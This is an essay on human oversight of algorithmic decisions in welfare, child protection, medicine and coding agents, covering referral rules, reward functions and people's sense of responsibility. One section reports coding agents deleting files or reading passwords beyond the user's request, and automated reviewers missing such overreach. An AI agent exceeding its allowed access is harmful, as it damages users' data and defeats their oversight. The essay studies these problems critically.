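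Recent trials measure what happened to the children. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes an experiment in another American child-protection agency, where teams of about five workers decided which families to investigate. The teams could consult a risk score for a random set of the 4,681 reports in the trial. Children in those families later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams didn't investigate more families overall or simply choose those with the highest scores. Notes from their discussions suggest that, because the score summarised a family's history, the teams could pay more attention to recent changes.

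*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a similar trial with 4,752 children's referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors could see a risk score, they arranged more services and foster placements for the children at highest predicted risk, and fewer children were reported again for maltreatment. Neither trial found that the score increased racial disparities.

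These results are encouraging, but both trials compared people who had a score with people who didn't. They show that a score can improve human decisions, but they don't test whether human review improves a system's decisions. A direct test would need a group of families for whom the algorithm decided alone, which Grimon and Mills say was legally and practically impossible. They instead estimated how the algorithm would have done by itself, and concluded that workers with the score would probably do better. That estimate is the best evidence here for human review of a welfare decision, though it is weaker than the randomised result.

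### Approving an AI agent's steps

The child-protection tools produced one number per case, whereas many AI agents ask their user for permission repeatedly as they work. The most common example is coding agents, which write software and run commands on the user's computer. They often stop many times an hour for the user to approve or reject an action.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. An agent can delete data or read a password while it works without leaving any trace in the finished code, so reviewing the code can miss these actions. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more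 often than those who didn't. Perhaps the heaviest users both see more incidents and face more approval requests.

The survey's 61% figure doesn't measure how many harmful actions developers let through. The developers were describing their own habits, and approving a harmless type of action without much thought may be sensible. Wu and colleagues also cite records from millions of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which experienced users more often let the agent act without asking but also interrupted it more often. These users had moved from in the loop to on the loop, and they may have been paying more attention than someone who clicks "approve" all day.

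*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about AI agents and users' files, and finds that the user's review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request didn't show what the action would do. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the file run. Because people mainly report things that go wrong, these numbers don't show how often automatic approval causes harm.

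Users have few good alternatives. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports that an analysis of 21 proposed systems and five commercial agents found that users often have to choose between approving actions repeatedly and relying on an automated reviewer whose reasoning they can't see. Automated reviewers also miss some actions that go beyond what the user asked for. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers wanted agents to be more reliable before giving them more freedom, but in more than half of their answers they also asked for limits on what agents can do, a clear view of what agents are doing, or a way to undo it.

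### Where review worked and where it failed

Sterz and colleagues list what a reviewer needs in theory. The evidence supports much of this, but it also shows that reviewers who meet several of the requirements can still make decisions worse.

Information that the reviewer has and the model lacks seems to matter most in catching errors. The hotline workers had heard the caller, and the best judges made good use of facts that the algorithm ignored. A reviewer who sees only the model's inputs has to judge the same facts better than the model does, which few people can do. But the weaker judges received the same reports as the better ones, so extra information can also mislead. A welfare office should tell its reviewers which facts the model leaves out and which of those have mattered in past cases. A phone call to the claimant will often provide more of these facts than another hour with the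 file.

The effect of time is harder to judge from these studies. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which time pressure made people rely more on machines, and the coding agents' users stopped reviewing when they got too many requests. Yet the child-protection teams in Grimon and Mills's experiment also had only minutes for each family, and they divided the work so that one person looked up records while another took notes. The bail judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. Reviewers seem to need enough time to find the facts that could change the decision. Even a short review may improve if the reviewer writes down her own view before she sees the system's, a method that Green says has worked in experiments.

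Feedback is often missing or misleading. Nothing reveals the mistake when a judge jails someone who would have come back to court, but the public hears about it when someone he released commits a violent crime. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, the weaker judges became much more likely to jail other, low-risk defendants, with no detectable reduction in misconduct. A welfare office could send its reviewers the outcomes of a random sample of their decisions, including the suspensions they approved, so that they don't learn only from scandals.

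In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they read students' conversations with an AI learning assistant and commented on its answers. The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything. Faas and colleagues then redesigned the interface. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to read made the work more interesting, and a feature for sharing examples made them feel less alone. They still didn't know whether their comments mattered, because the team used the comments to update the assistant only once. The study shows why a better interface may not be enough, though it had few participants and didn't measure how many of the assistant's errors the tutors caught.

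**Authority to disagree** must exist in practice as well as on paper. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and didn't receive a recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30–40%. Albright explains this by saying that recommendations change the consequences of a decision for the judge, which would make sense if a judge who follows one is easier to defend when something goes wrong. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to jail high-risk defendants just before the vote, with little change in misconduct. Disagreeing with a recommendation had become riskier for these judges, although their legal authority to do so hadn't changed.

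The authority to overrule a system doesn't improve decisions when the reviewer has nothing to add. The bail judges could overrule the algorithm freely, and most of them made its decisions worse. An office that finds the same problem among its own reviewers could give them better information, limit them to the kinds of override that help, or spend the money for review on improving the model instead.

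### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Few laws require an office to find out how well its reviewers catch errors. Green examined 41 laws, bills and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, 14 stressed that humans must keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". He argues that most of the evidence suggests people can't provide the protection these policies promise. Governments adopt algorithms because they expect the predictions to be better than officials' own, then rely on the same officials to catch the algorithms' mistakes.

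More importantly, he argues that such policies do harm even when the reviewers themselves don't. By promising that a person will check the results, an agency can win approval for an algorithm that the public would otherwise reject. The promise also gives the agency someone to blame. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise, but when people objected, it described the output as only a "second opinion". In Detroit, police arrested a Black man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

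Green concludes that if an algorithm needs many overrides, the agency should improve it or stop using it. This is right about Detroit, but too strong as a general rule. In the bird experiment, the AI was wrong more than a quarter of the time, and people who used it still did better than people who worked alone. The child-protection trials, which appeared after Green's article, also show that officials can use an imperfect score well. But the trials don't justify the policies he criticises, because an office can comply with most of those policies without providing any of the conditions that helped the workers.

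He proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify it in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and then obtain public approval. A welfare office could gather that evidence by thoroughly investigating a few hundred randomly chosen proposed suspensions and comparing the findings with what its reviewers decided under normal conditions. It could then publish how many wrongful suspensions the reviewers caught and how many correct ones they cancelled. The office would have to repeat the test regularly, because each new version of the model makes different mistakes and reviewers may become less attentive over time.

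## Deciding in advance with referral rules and reward functions

An office that has measured where its reviewers help and where they do harm can use a *referral rule*, which sends some claims to a person and leaves the rest to the system. With reinforcement learning, people are further from the individual case, because they choose a reward function and the system works out which actions to take. In both approaches, people make their main decisions before any claimant's file arrives.

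### Which claims go to a person

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) argues that the choice to refer a case to a person should depend on how good that person is, as well as on how unsure the system is. In its example, a program that looks for melanoma is poor at recognising the kind that has no pigment. If the program referred every case it was unsure about, it would pass those patients to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising this kind, the patients may be better off with the program. The paper proposes *learning to defer*, in which training takes account of the person's mistakes as well as the program's.

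Let s be the system's chance of being right about a claim, h the caseworker's chance, and c the cost of her time, measured in wrong decisions. If the system decides, the expected cost is 1 − s. If it refers the claim, the expected cost is (1 − h) + c. Referring is cheaper when

h − c > s.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that without the time cost this kind of rule gives the fewest errors, and noted that a cost for consulting the expert is easy to add. Suppose the office sets c at 0.05, which means that it would accept one more wrong decision to save twenty referrals. It has three kinds of claim:

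| Claimant | System right | Caseworker right | Caseworker minus cost | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried, with regular payslips | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.85 | System |
| Self-employed | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 | Caseworker |
| Paid partly from abroad | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | System |

Only the self-employed claimant's file goes to a caseworker. The system decides the claim with income from abroad, although it will get four in ten such claims wrong, because the caseworker would get more of them wrong. The system would still decide that claim if the caseworker's time cost nothing.

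This looks perverse, but the obvious rule does worse. Take 100 claims of each kind, and compare the rule with one that refers everything the system is less than 75% sure about:

| Rule | Wrong decisions | Cost of time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System decides everything | 73 | 0 | 73 |
| Refer when the system is unsure | 68 | 10 | 78 |
| Refer when h − c > s | 63 | 5 | 68 |

By the office's own accounting, sending caseworkers all the difficult claims is worse than sending them none.

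Mozannar and Sontag also show that developers can go wrong by training the model first and adding the referral rule afterwards. A simple model can't be good at everything, so if experts already judge one group well, training should concentrate on the others. For the welfare office, the model that best complements its caseworkers might be poor at self-employed claims and better at the rest. But if the office later cuts its staff and lets the model decide every claim, the model will be deciding self-employed claims that its developers never meant it to handle.

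### What accuracy leaves out

The rule allocates claims by accuracy and has no term for who ought to decide. If the system proposes suspending a salaried claimant's payments, no caseworker will look at her file, because the system is so good at claims like hers. Susienka would say that she is still owed a human decision. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) describes a "non-delegable core" of decisions that involve fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences or moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance. It holds that such decisions are legitimate only if human authority is present in the act of deciding, however good a system's outputs are. The decision to stop someone's rent money plausibly belongs in that core.

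An office could add a bonus v to the formula for a human decision, so that it refers a claim when h − c + v > s. To send the salaried claimants to a caseworker, v would have to exceed 0.12. For every 100 of these claims, the office would accept seven more wrong decisions and use caseworker time valued the same as another five. The bonus at least makes this tradeoff explicit. But someone who thinks a human decision is a right won't accept that its value should depend on how accurate the system is this year. They would want the office to require a caseworker for every suspension first, and use the rule only for the remaining decisions.

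The claimant with income from abroad has a different complaint, which is that the rule picks the less bad of two deciders when it may be more sensible to delay the decision. Suppose a caseworker could phone the foreign employer, and that this would make her right 85% of the time, with a deduction of 0.15 for the call. Her score would then be 0.70, the system's would still be 0.60, and the claim would go to her. The original figure of 0.55 therefore described what she could do with the file as it stood, not her ability in general. If an office gives its staff too little time, it will find them inaccurate, and the rule will then send them fewer claims.

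The simple version also treats all errors as equally serious, but that is easier to fix. Mozannar and Sontag's general formula can give different mistakes different weights, so the office could keep its nine-to-one weighting.

Madras and colleagues argue that if a doctor's decisions are biased against some group, a less biased model should refer fewer of that group's cases to the doctor. This protects patients from the doctor's prejudice. But in a welfare office, the claimants whom caseworkers treat worst would seldom reach a caseworker, and the office would have less reason to address the prejudice. In the researchers' experiments, models that could defer to a human improved accuracy or fairness, but the experiments used partly artificial data and simulated decision-makers, so they couldn't show how an office would respond.

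### When the estimates are wrong

The rule depends on accurate estimates of s and h. The estimate of s can mislead, because the model scored the funeral deposits at 0.93 without the letter that would explain them. Mozannar and Sontag acknowledge that it is hard to identify when an expert's extra information will help without having access to that information. At most, a model can learn from past claims that caseworkers tend to do better when deposits follow a certain pattern, and it won't learn this if funerals are rare. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) warns about systems that fail to refer cases where the underlying model is unreliable, and advises checking the referral rate for this problem before relying on it. An office could do so by sending caseworkers a random sample of the claims that the rule would have left to the system.

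The other estimate, h, changes with the rule. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) first tested three referral methods on chest X-rays. About 3% of the X-rays in the training data showed a collapsed lung. When the methods referred about a tenth of all cases, they referred between 38% and 48% of the collapsed lungs. A hospital may want exactly this, but the person then receives an unusual mixture of cases.

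To see whether the mixture matters, they asked 226 people to sort 150 pictures of galaxies into smooth and not smooth. Some people received equal numbers of each, while others received sets in which nine in ten were of one kind. People did worse on whichever kind was common, correctly classifying 72% of the smooth galaxies when half the pictures were smooth but only 62% when nine in ten were.

This is odd, because people searching for rare things, such as weapons in luggage, usually miss them. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that the participants behaved like students who have answered "C" five times in a row and change a correct answer because the pattern looks wrong. In the lopsided groups, people who switched answers after a long run were more likely to be mistaken. The explanation is tentative, and the participants were online volunteers who never learned whether they were right. But if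 caseworkers do the same, a long run of honest claimants could lead them to suspend the next one just because the run was long. Telling caseworkers that the mixture may be uneven would be a simple precaution.

Tiredness can also lower h, and *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) tries to account for this in the rule. This is sensible, but if the rule sends caseworkers fewer claims late in the day, a claimant's chance of a human decision also depends on when her file comes up.

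*Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) notes that under learning to defer, the person has no part in the cases the system keeps. It proposes a method in which the person makes every decision and the system selects only which information to show her. This answers the objection about who ought to decide, but it gives up the time savings that made referral attractive. The system also still has a good deal of influence, since a caseworker who is shown the deposits but not the letter may make the wrong decision as a result.

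### A reward for treating septic shock

A referral rule at least settles who will judge each claim. With reinforcement learning, officials may know only what the system is trained to maximise. Medicine has the best-documented examples, because researchers have had to write down their reward functions.

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. If sepsis becomes septic shock, fluids alone can't maintain the patient's blood pressure, and doctors add drugs called vasopressors. More than 40% of these patients die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, and doctors still disagree about the right balance between fluids and drugs. They adjust the treatment repeatedly as the patient's condition changes, and reinforcement learning is meant for this kind of repeated decision.

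The best-known early attempt was the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. It learned dosing from hospital records and recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence* recounts that patients whose actual doses came closest to the recommended ones survived most often. The evidence for the recommendations is weaker than this suggests, because doctors may give the most unusual doses to patients who are already dying. The distance from the recommended dose would then reflect how ill the patient was.

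*Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* describes a similar model by Raghu and colleagues that received a reward only at the end of a patient's record, which was positive if the patient survived. This reward measures the most important outcome but ignores the survivors' condition. It is also hard to learn from, because a single number at the end reflects the combined effect of every dose. Researchers therefore often add rewards for signs of progress and then have to decide how much weight to give each one.

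Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, did this for a narrower decision. Doctors usually start with norepinephrine and may add a second drug, vasopressin, but nobody knows the best time to add it. The researchers trained a model on the records of 3,608 patients in California to choose each hour, for up to five days, whether to start vasopressin. The reward combined death in hospital with changes in blood pressure, lactate (a blood chemical), an organ failure score and the norepinephrine dose. The researchers fixed the weight of each part beforehand. They had no data on survivors' later mental or physical health, so the reward left these out.

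Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, examined those weights. The reward function subtracted 20 points for a death and added one for a reduction in the norepinephrine dose. The team that chose these numbers had not calibrated them against evidence. Small rewards can add up hour by hour until they outweigh the penalty for death, which takes 21 reductions if we ignore the other parts of the reward and the discount for later hours. No doctor would endorse that exchange, and presumably nobody on the team meant to propose it.

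Vasopressin, like norepinephrine, raises blood pressure, so doctors who start it can often reduce the norepinephrine. The dose term, which rewards lower norepinephrine doses, therefore partly rewards giving vasopressin, whether or not it saves the patient. This might help explain why, in records from 227 other hospitals, the model would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, while doctors had started it in 31%.

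Patients whose treatment matched the model's advice had 19% lower odds of dying in hospital, but this result was no longer statistically significant when the team gave every part of the reward equal weight. Murray and colleagues point out that equal weighting made death count for even less, so it wasn't the most useful check. They would prefer a version in which the small rewards can never exceed the penalty for death. The records also lacked important facts, such as the site of the infection and when doctors brought it under control. Randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs have found at most a small effect on deaths, which could be chance. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical-care specialist Natalie Achamallah said the study doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better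 than clinicians do.

So far, nobody has needed to stop the model, because Kalimouttou and colleagues tested it only on past records. They called for randomised trials before anyone uses it at the bedside. If it only gave advice, a doctor could refuse that advice. Thirteen hospitals in Utah and Idaho are comparing two simple thresholds for starting vasopressin, according to the *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial. Doctors there can depart from whichever threshold is in force. The trial doesn't test the model, but it will give doctors better grounds for judging the model's advice.

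### Judging one step in a series

A doctor who can refuse each recommendation still has to judge whether it is good. This is harder than judging a single prediction, because the value of an action depends partly on what happens next, including what the system will do.

Suppose a welfare system proposes to send a claimant a letter asking for bank statements, and a caseworker has to approve it. Sending the letter scores −1 point. Seven in ten claimants reply, which settles the claim and scores 10. If a caseworker phones the other three, that settles their claims too, but each settlement scores only 6 because the calls take time. The letter's expected value is then −1 + 7 + 1.8 = 7.8. If the system instead suspends everyone who doesn't reply, and the office puts the average harm of a suspension at 30 points, the letter's expected value is −1 + 7 − 9 = −3. Because the letter is identical in both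 cases, the caseworker has to see the plan for claimants who don't reply before she can tell whether to approve it. If she approves letters one at a time without seeing the plan, she may never discover that she is approving the first step of a suspension.

Past records can only partly show how a new policy would have done. Researchers estimate this by giving more weight to patients whose doctors happened to act as the policy would have, but few patients match over a long series of decisions. If a doctor's choice had a 90% chance of matching the policy each hour, only 8% of patients would have matching treatment for a whole day. In the vasopressin study, doctors and the model both started the drug in 2,362 patients, but in the same hour in only 14% of them. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, call this a severe problem for judging both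 treatments during training and the finished policy. They attribute it to how little anyone understands sepsis. A welfare office would understand its own letters better, but its records would also contain few matching cases wherever the new policy did something that caseworkers had rarely tried.

### Prompts that nobody approves

Some health apps already let an algorithm act without anyone approving each step. Researchers have run trials in which an algorithm chooses messages to encourage people to exercise, lose weight, take their medicine or stop smoking. Oralytics, a trial for people at risk of dental disease, is unusually well documented. Between September 2023 and July 2024, 79 patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles received an electric toothbrush with sensors and an app. An algorithm decided twice a day for 70 days whether to send each patient a message about brushing, making about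 11,000 decisions in all.

Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, built their reward starting with a measure of brushing quality, Q. Q is the number of seconds spent brushing minus the number spent pressing too hard, capped at 180. Someone who brushes for 130 seconds and presses too hard for 20 of them scores 110. Because of the cap, the algorithm gets no extra reward for making people brush for ten minutes.

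A message can help today and still do harm, because people who receive too many stop reading them. The algorithm was of a simple kind that doesn't work out later effects for itself, since the trial would produce too little data about each person for that. The team therefore estimated those effects by hand and subtracted a charge, C:

reward = Q − C.

The penalty applied only when the algorithm sent a message to someone who had recently received messages about 80% of the time, or about half the time if they already brushed well. If the penalty were ten seconds, a message likely to add only six seconds of brushing wouldn't be worth sending. The scientists on the team chose the cut-offs and tuned the size of the penalty in simulations based on earlier brushing data. Participants chose their usual brushing times, but not how many messages were too many. The reward also didn't account for tooth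 decay and gum disease, which brushing is meant to prevent, or for whether people disliked the messages.

The trial was deliberately designed so that hardly anyone could intervene. Trella, Zhang and colleagues explain in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024) that American rules for publicly funded trials require researchers to register the treatment in advance. If staff had adjusted the algorithm whenever they disliked its choices, other scientists couldn't have known what the trial had tested. So the team planned in advance for failures. For example, if the system couldn't produce a schedule of messages, it would choose each message by the equivalent of a coin toss. Even the monitoring was automatic. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) reports that ten people had tried a pilot version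 first.

Protecting the evaluation is a good reason to keep people out of the loop here because so little is at stake. The participants had agreed to take part, and they could ignore a useless message. If a welfare office used the same argument to stop caseworkers from intervening, claimants whose payments were suspended would suffer for the sake of the office's research.

### Whether choosing the goal is enough

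People who defend such systems can say that humans still make the decision that matters, and are responsible for the results, because they choose the goal and the system works out how to reach it. This is a fair answer to officials who want to disown what their system did. If they rewarded it for paying out less money, they can't call it an accident when claimants give up.

This account overstates what people control, though, as the vasopressin study shows. The researchers kept the same goal throughout, to help patients survive and recover. But when they lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95, the link between following the model's advice and lower mortality weakened and was no longer statistically significant. It also lost significance when the model made a choice every two hours instead of every hour. Few people would call the length of a time step a goal, yet it affected whether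 following the advice seemed to save lives. A hospital director who had approved only the aim of fewer deaths would not have approved, or even known about, much of what determined the treatment.

The reward may also differ from the goal. Trella and colleagues accounted for this by training the algorithm on Q − C but judging its success by Q alone. A welfare office should also keep the two separate, and judge its policy by a measure the policy was not trained to optimise, such as the number of wrongful suspensions that investigators find in a random sample.

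*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that it can be rational to delegate a particular type of problem to a system whose aims differ moderately from one's own, if the system is sufficiently more accurate or can do enough that one couldn't. People do this when they hire a financial adviser whose fees they would rather not pay. Those investors bear the loss themselves if the choice goes badly. But when a welfare office delegates decisions to such a system, the office gets the savings, while a bad decision can leave a claimant without money for rent.

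Whether choosing the goal is enough to make officials responsible depends on the kind of responsibility. It is enough for accountability, because an office that uses a system to act on its behalf should repay the people it harms. It isn't enough for answerability, because a claimant who asks why her payment stopped learns nothing from hearing that the system was maximising a sum. Blame and tracing both depend on what the officials found out about the policy's behaviour before they used it. They can learn a good deal by running it on old records, a test which showed that the vasopressin model would nearly triple the use of the drug. A director who went ahead after seeing that figure would be responsible for the result in a way that one who had read only the reward function would not.

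*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* discusses the general claim that decisions made within human-designed rules are themselves human decisions. Its non-delegable core implies that designing the rules isn't enough for some decisions. That seems right for suspensions, because however carefully officials choose the reward, nobody is there to notice something it left out, such as a funeral. Requiring a human to make each decision would be excessive for toothbrushing messages. The welfare office could likewise let a learned policy choose when to send letters and reminders but leave every suspension to a caseworker. It would still have to count the claimants who drop out after a letter, since a policy that can't suspend anyone may still learn to send letters that make people give up.

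## How responsible people feel when a machine shares the decision

A caseworker who has to approve every suspension may still feel that the system made the decision. Her feeling doesn't settle whether she is responsible. If she never opened the file, she can deserve blame for a wrongful suspension even if she feels no guilt. A careful colleague can feel guilty about a mistake she couldn't have prevented. But an office that puts a person in the loop usually hopes she will treat the decision as her own, and whether she does may depend on how responsible she feels.

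Psychologists call the experience of controlling one's own actions and their effects the *sense of agency*. *Sense of Agency* (Haggard, 2026) distinguishes this experience from the facts about who did what, and from the judgements that people or courts make about those facts. The feeling can be wrong. After certain brain injuries, a patient's hand may reach for nearby objects while the patient experiences the movement as somebody else's. Some people with psychosis feel they control events they have no influence over.

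The usual explanation for why a movement feels like one's own is that the brain predicts its result and finds that the prediction matches what the senses report. Haggard thinks this explanation is incomplete, because people also infer afterwards that they must have caused something, as they would infer the cause of any other event. This feeling of control also comes in degrees and at different levels. Someone who books a holiday with one click controls a finger and, less directly, a trip. A caseworker who clicks "approve" controls her finger just as well, but she may have very little control over whether a family loses its income.

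Some experiments measure people's feeling of control, and others measure their feeling of moral responsibility. These feelings differ somewhat, since people are in full control of many things that don't matter.

### Asking people and timing them

The simplest way to measure how responsible people feel is to have them rate how much control or responsibility they felt, for example from 1 to 100. This is cheap and asks directly about the feeling being studied, but people may report what they think the facts imply, or what makes them look good, rather than what they felt. The question can also seem bizarre when nobody else could have pressed the button.

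Another method, *intentional binding*, avoids the question by using an illusion about time. In the original experiment, participants watched a rotating clock hand and pressed a key, which caused a tone a quarter of a second later. They then judged when they had pressed the key or heard the tone. They placed the press slightly later than in trials without a tone, and the tone slightly earlier than in trials without a press. A voluntary act and its effect therefore seemed closer together than they were. The illusion disappeared when the movement was passive, and later studies found that it was weaker when participants acted on orders. Many researchers concluded that the size of the illusion measures the sense of agency.

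That conclusion is now in serious doubt. The virtual-reality experiment in *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* found equally strong binding when people did nothing intentional, as long as what they perceived matched in time and place. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency in embodied joint*, ran a direct test with a machine as partner. In their experiment, 46 students used a motorised arm to move a cursor to a virtual button. Pressing it caused a tone after 300, 500 or 700 milliseconds, and the students estimated the delay. In some trials a student controlled the cursor alone, in others two students shared it, and in others a computer picked the button and pulled the student's hand towards it.

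At the end, the students rated how much control they had felt over pressing the button in each condition, from −3 to +3. The average was 2.6 when they worked alone, 0.2 with another student and −2.2 with the computer. Their average estimate of the delay was about 495 milliseconds when they worked alone and 488 with the computer, a difference small enough to be chance. If binding measured the feeling of control, the delays should have seemed much longer with the computer.

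Woolford and Suzuki think that binding mainly reflects how well people can predict the result of a movement, whoever chose it. One of their findings gives some support to binding as a measure of agency. When two students shared the cursor, those who reported more agency also showed stronger binding, and they were usually the ones who led the movement. But the leader can also predict the cursor better, so the finding fits Woolford and Suzuki's explanation too. The agency ratings are also fairly crude, because the students gave them only once, after an hour of trials.

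Other recent papers are blunter. One is titled *No evidence in favor of the existence of "intentional" binding* (2024), and *Intentional Binding Merely A Procedural Confound* argues that flawed experimental procedures may have produced the effect. *The sense of agency in near and far space* calls it a misinterpretation to treat binding as a measure of an implicit sense of agency. Researchers who still use the method reply that it works for voluntary actions if they are compared with a closely matched condition in which nobody acts. Even if they are right, a welfare office would learn little by timing its caseworkers' clicks. Caseworkers' own reports of how responsible they feel are imperfect, but they concern the decision rather than the interval after a keypress.

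### When ratings and timing disagree

Le, Burke and Bayliss, in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense*, used both measures in two online experiments with about a hundred people each. Participants pressed a key to stop a circle growing on the screen. They lost fewer points the longer they waited, but lost the most if the circle turned red. In some rounds they worked with "Bobby", a smiling emoji that could also stop the circle. Bobby was a simple script that stopped the circle in fewer than a third of the rounds, but participants believed it was an artificial partner that could act at will.

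With Bobby present, participants' average rating of their control fell from 69 to 63 out of 100 in the first experiment and from 72 to 62 in the second. The researchers counted only rounds that participants ended themselves, so the drop doesn't simply come from rounds that Bobby ended. Binding, however, increased. When participants reproduced the interval between stopping the circle and seeing it change colour, they made it slightly shorter with Bobby than alone, which would normally indicate more agency. In some rounds of the second experiment, Bobby only watched, and neither measure differed detectably from when participants worked alone. The possibility of Bobby acting seems to have mattered more than its presence.

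Le and colleagues suggest that ratings reflect whom people consciously hold responsible, whereas binding reflects how strongly the mind links an action to its effect. That may be right, but the evidence for the change in binding was weak, and the same doubts remain about what binding measures. The change in ratings is more reliable and more relevant to oversight. People felt less in control of a result they had brought about themselves, just because a machine could have done it instead.

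In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), military cadets played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack, given the enemies present and the risk of harming others. They decided either alone or with support from an aggressive or a conservative AI system. The cadets reported less responsibility when they had support from either system, and their implicit sense of agency rose when the decision was morally difficult. Because these results come from different comparisons, they don't show that AI support moves the two measures in opposite directions, though they resemble the earlier split.

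The AI's input also influenced the cadets' decisions in the difficult cases, where their own judgement mattered most, and they felt less responsible when they used the system. Together, these effects should worry an army that relies on its operators' judgement.

### A drone with one button

Some designs limit the person's choice much more directly. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten videos from the drone. Thirty seconds into each video, an alarm announced a problem, such as bad weather or a broken camera. Ten seconds later, the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. The person had up to seven seconds to pick one or reject them all.

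A simulated AI system greyed out some actions as unsafe, leaving overseers with six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on their group. In the first nine rounds, the correct action was always available. In the tenth, every action crashed the drone, so that everyone would experience at least one crash. Participants then rated how responsible they and others were.

People who could select only one action felt less responsible for a crash than people in any other group. They also thought they had contributed less to it and known less about the situation. There was no detectable difference in how responsible people felt when they had two, four or six actions.

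The group with one action also decided most accurately, because only the correct button worked. Cutting the choice from six actions to two brought no detectable gain in accuracy. The system removed the least suitable actions first, and participants may rarely have wanted those. So no version of the support both improved decisions and preserved participants' feeling of responsibility. Faas and colleagues therefore ask whether the law should require human oversight where a safer design leaves the human with nothing useful to add.

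Faas and colleagues also conclude, more hopefully, that designers can remove bad options without weakening people's sense of responsibility, provided that a meaningful choice remains. But they warn that a company that wants its overseers to feel responsible could be tempted to leave them only a *pseudo-choice*, such as one sensible action and one that nobody would pick. Suppose a welfare office's screen offered only "suspend the payment" and "close the claim for good". A caseworker who chose to suspend the payment might feel that she had spared the claimant something, and she would be easier to blame, although she had no way to keep the money coming. Faas and colleagues think that such oversight should not satisfy the EU's AI Act, and that it would be unreasonable to hold the overseer morally responsible.

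The button for rejecting every action was itself a pseudo-choice because it couldn't save the drone, and participants used it in fewer than 2% of decisions. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how responsible the caseworker feels when she can only approve or cancel a suspension, because cancelling does change the outcome. She may well feel more responsible than the participants did.

Another problem with the experiment is that the groups had different experiences before the final round. People with several options made more mistakes in the early rounds, so they had probably already crashed the drone themselves. Some of their stronger sense of responsibility may have come from those crashes rather than from the number of buttons. Nobody could have prevented the crash in the final round, so if participants with six options were thinking of that one, they were wrong to feel responsible,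 though understandably, because the options looked plausible. The participants were also untrained volunteers with nothing real at stake.

Participants rated the AI about as responsible as its developer. The number of options did not affect how responsible they considered the developer. The paper's abstract reports no change for the AI either, but its results include a difference between one option and six. Faas and colleagues worry that an overseer who sees the system as a moral agent may assume it has already weighed the moral considerations, and so not weigh them herself.

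### A dial that nobody has to explain

Feeling less responsible would matter much more if it changed what people do. The best-known evidence comes from *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025). It covers 13 studies with more than 8,000 people, according to a summary of the same title by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research.

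The main task was to report ten rolls of a die. Participants earned one cent for reporting a 1, two cents for a 2, and so on. An honest person would earn about 35 cents on average and someone who always reported a 6 would earn 60. Some people reported the rolls themselves. Others gave instructions to a machine that reported for them, and the instructions took one of three forms:

| Who reports | What the person specifies | Share who were honest |
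|---|---|---|
| The person | Each report | 95% |
| A machine that follows rules | The number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A machine that learns from examples | Which of three sets of past reports to train it on | About half |
| A machine that pursues a goal | A point on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | 12–16% |

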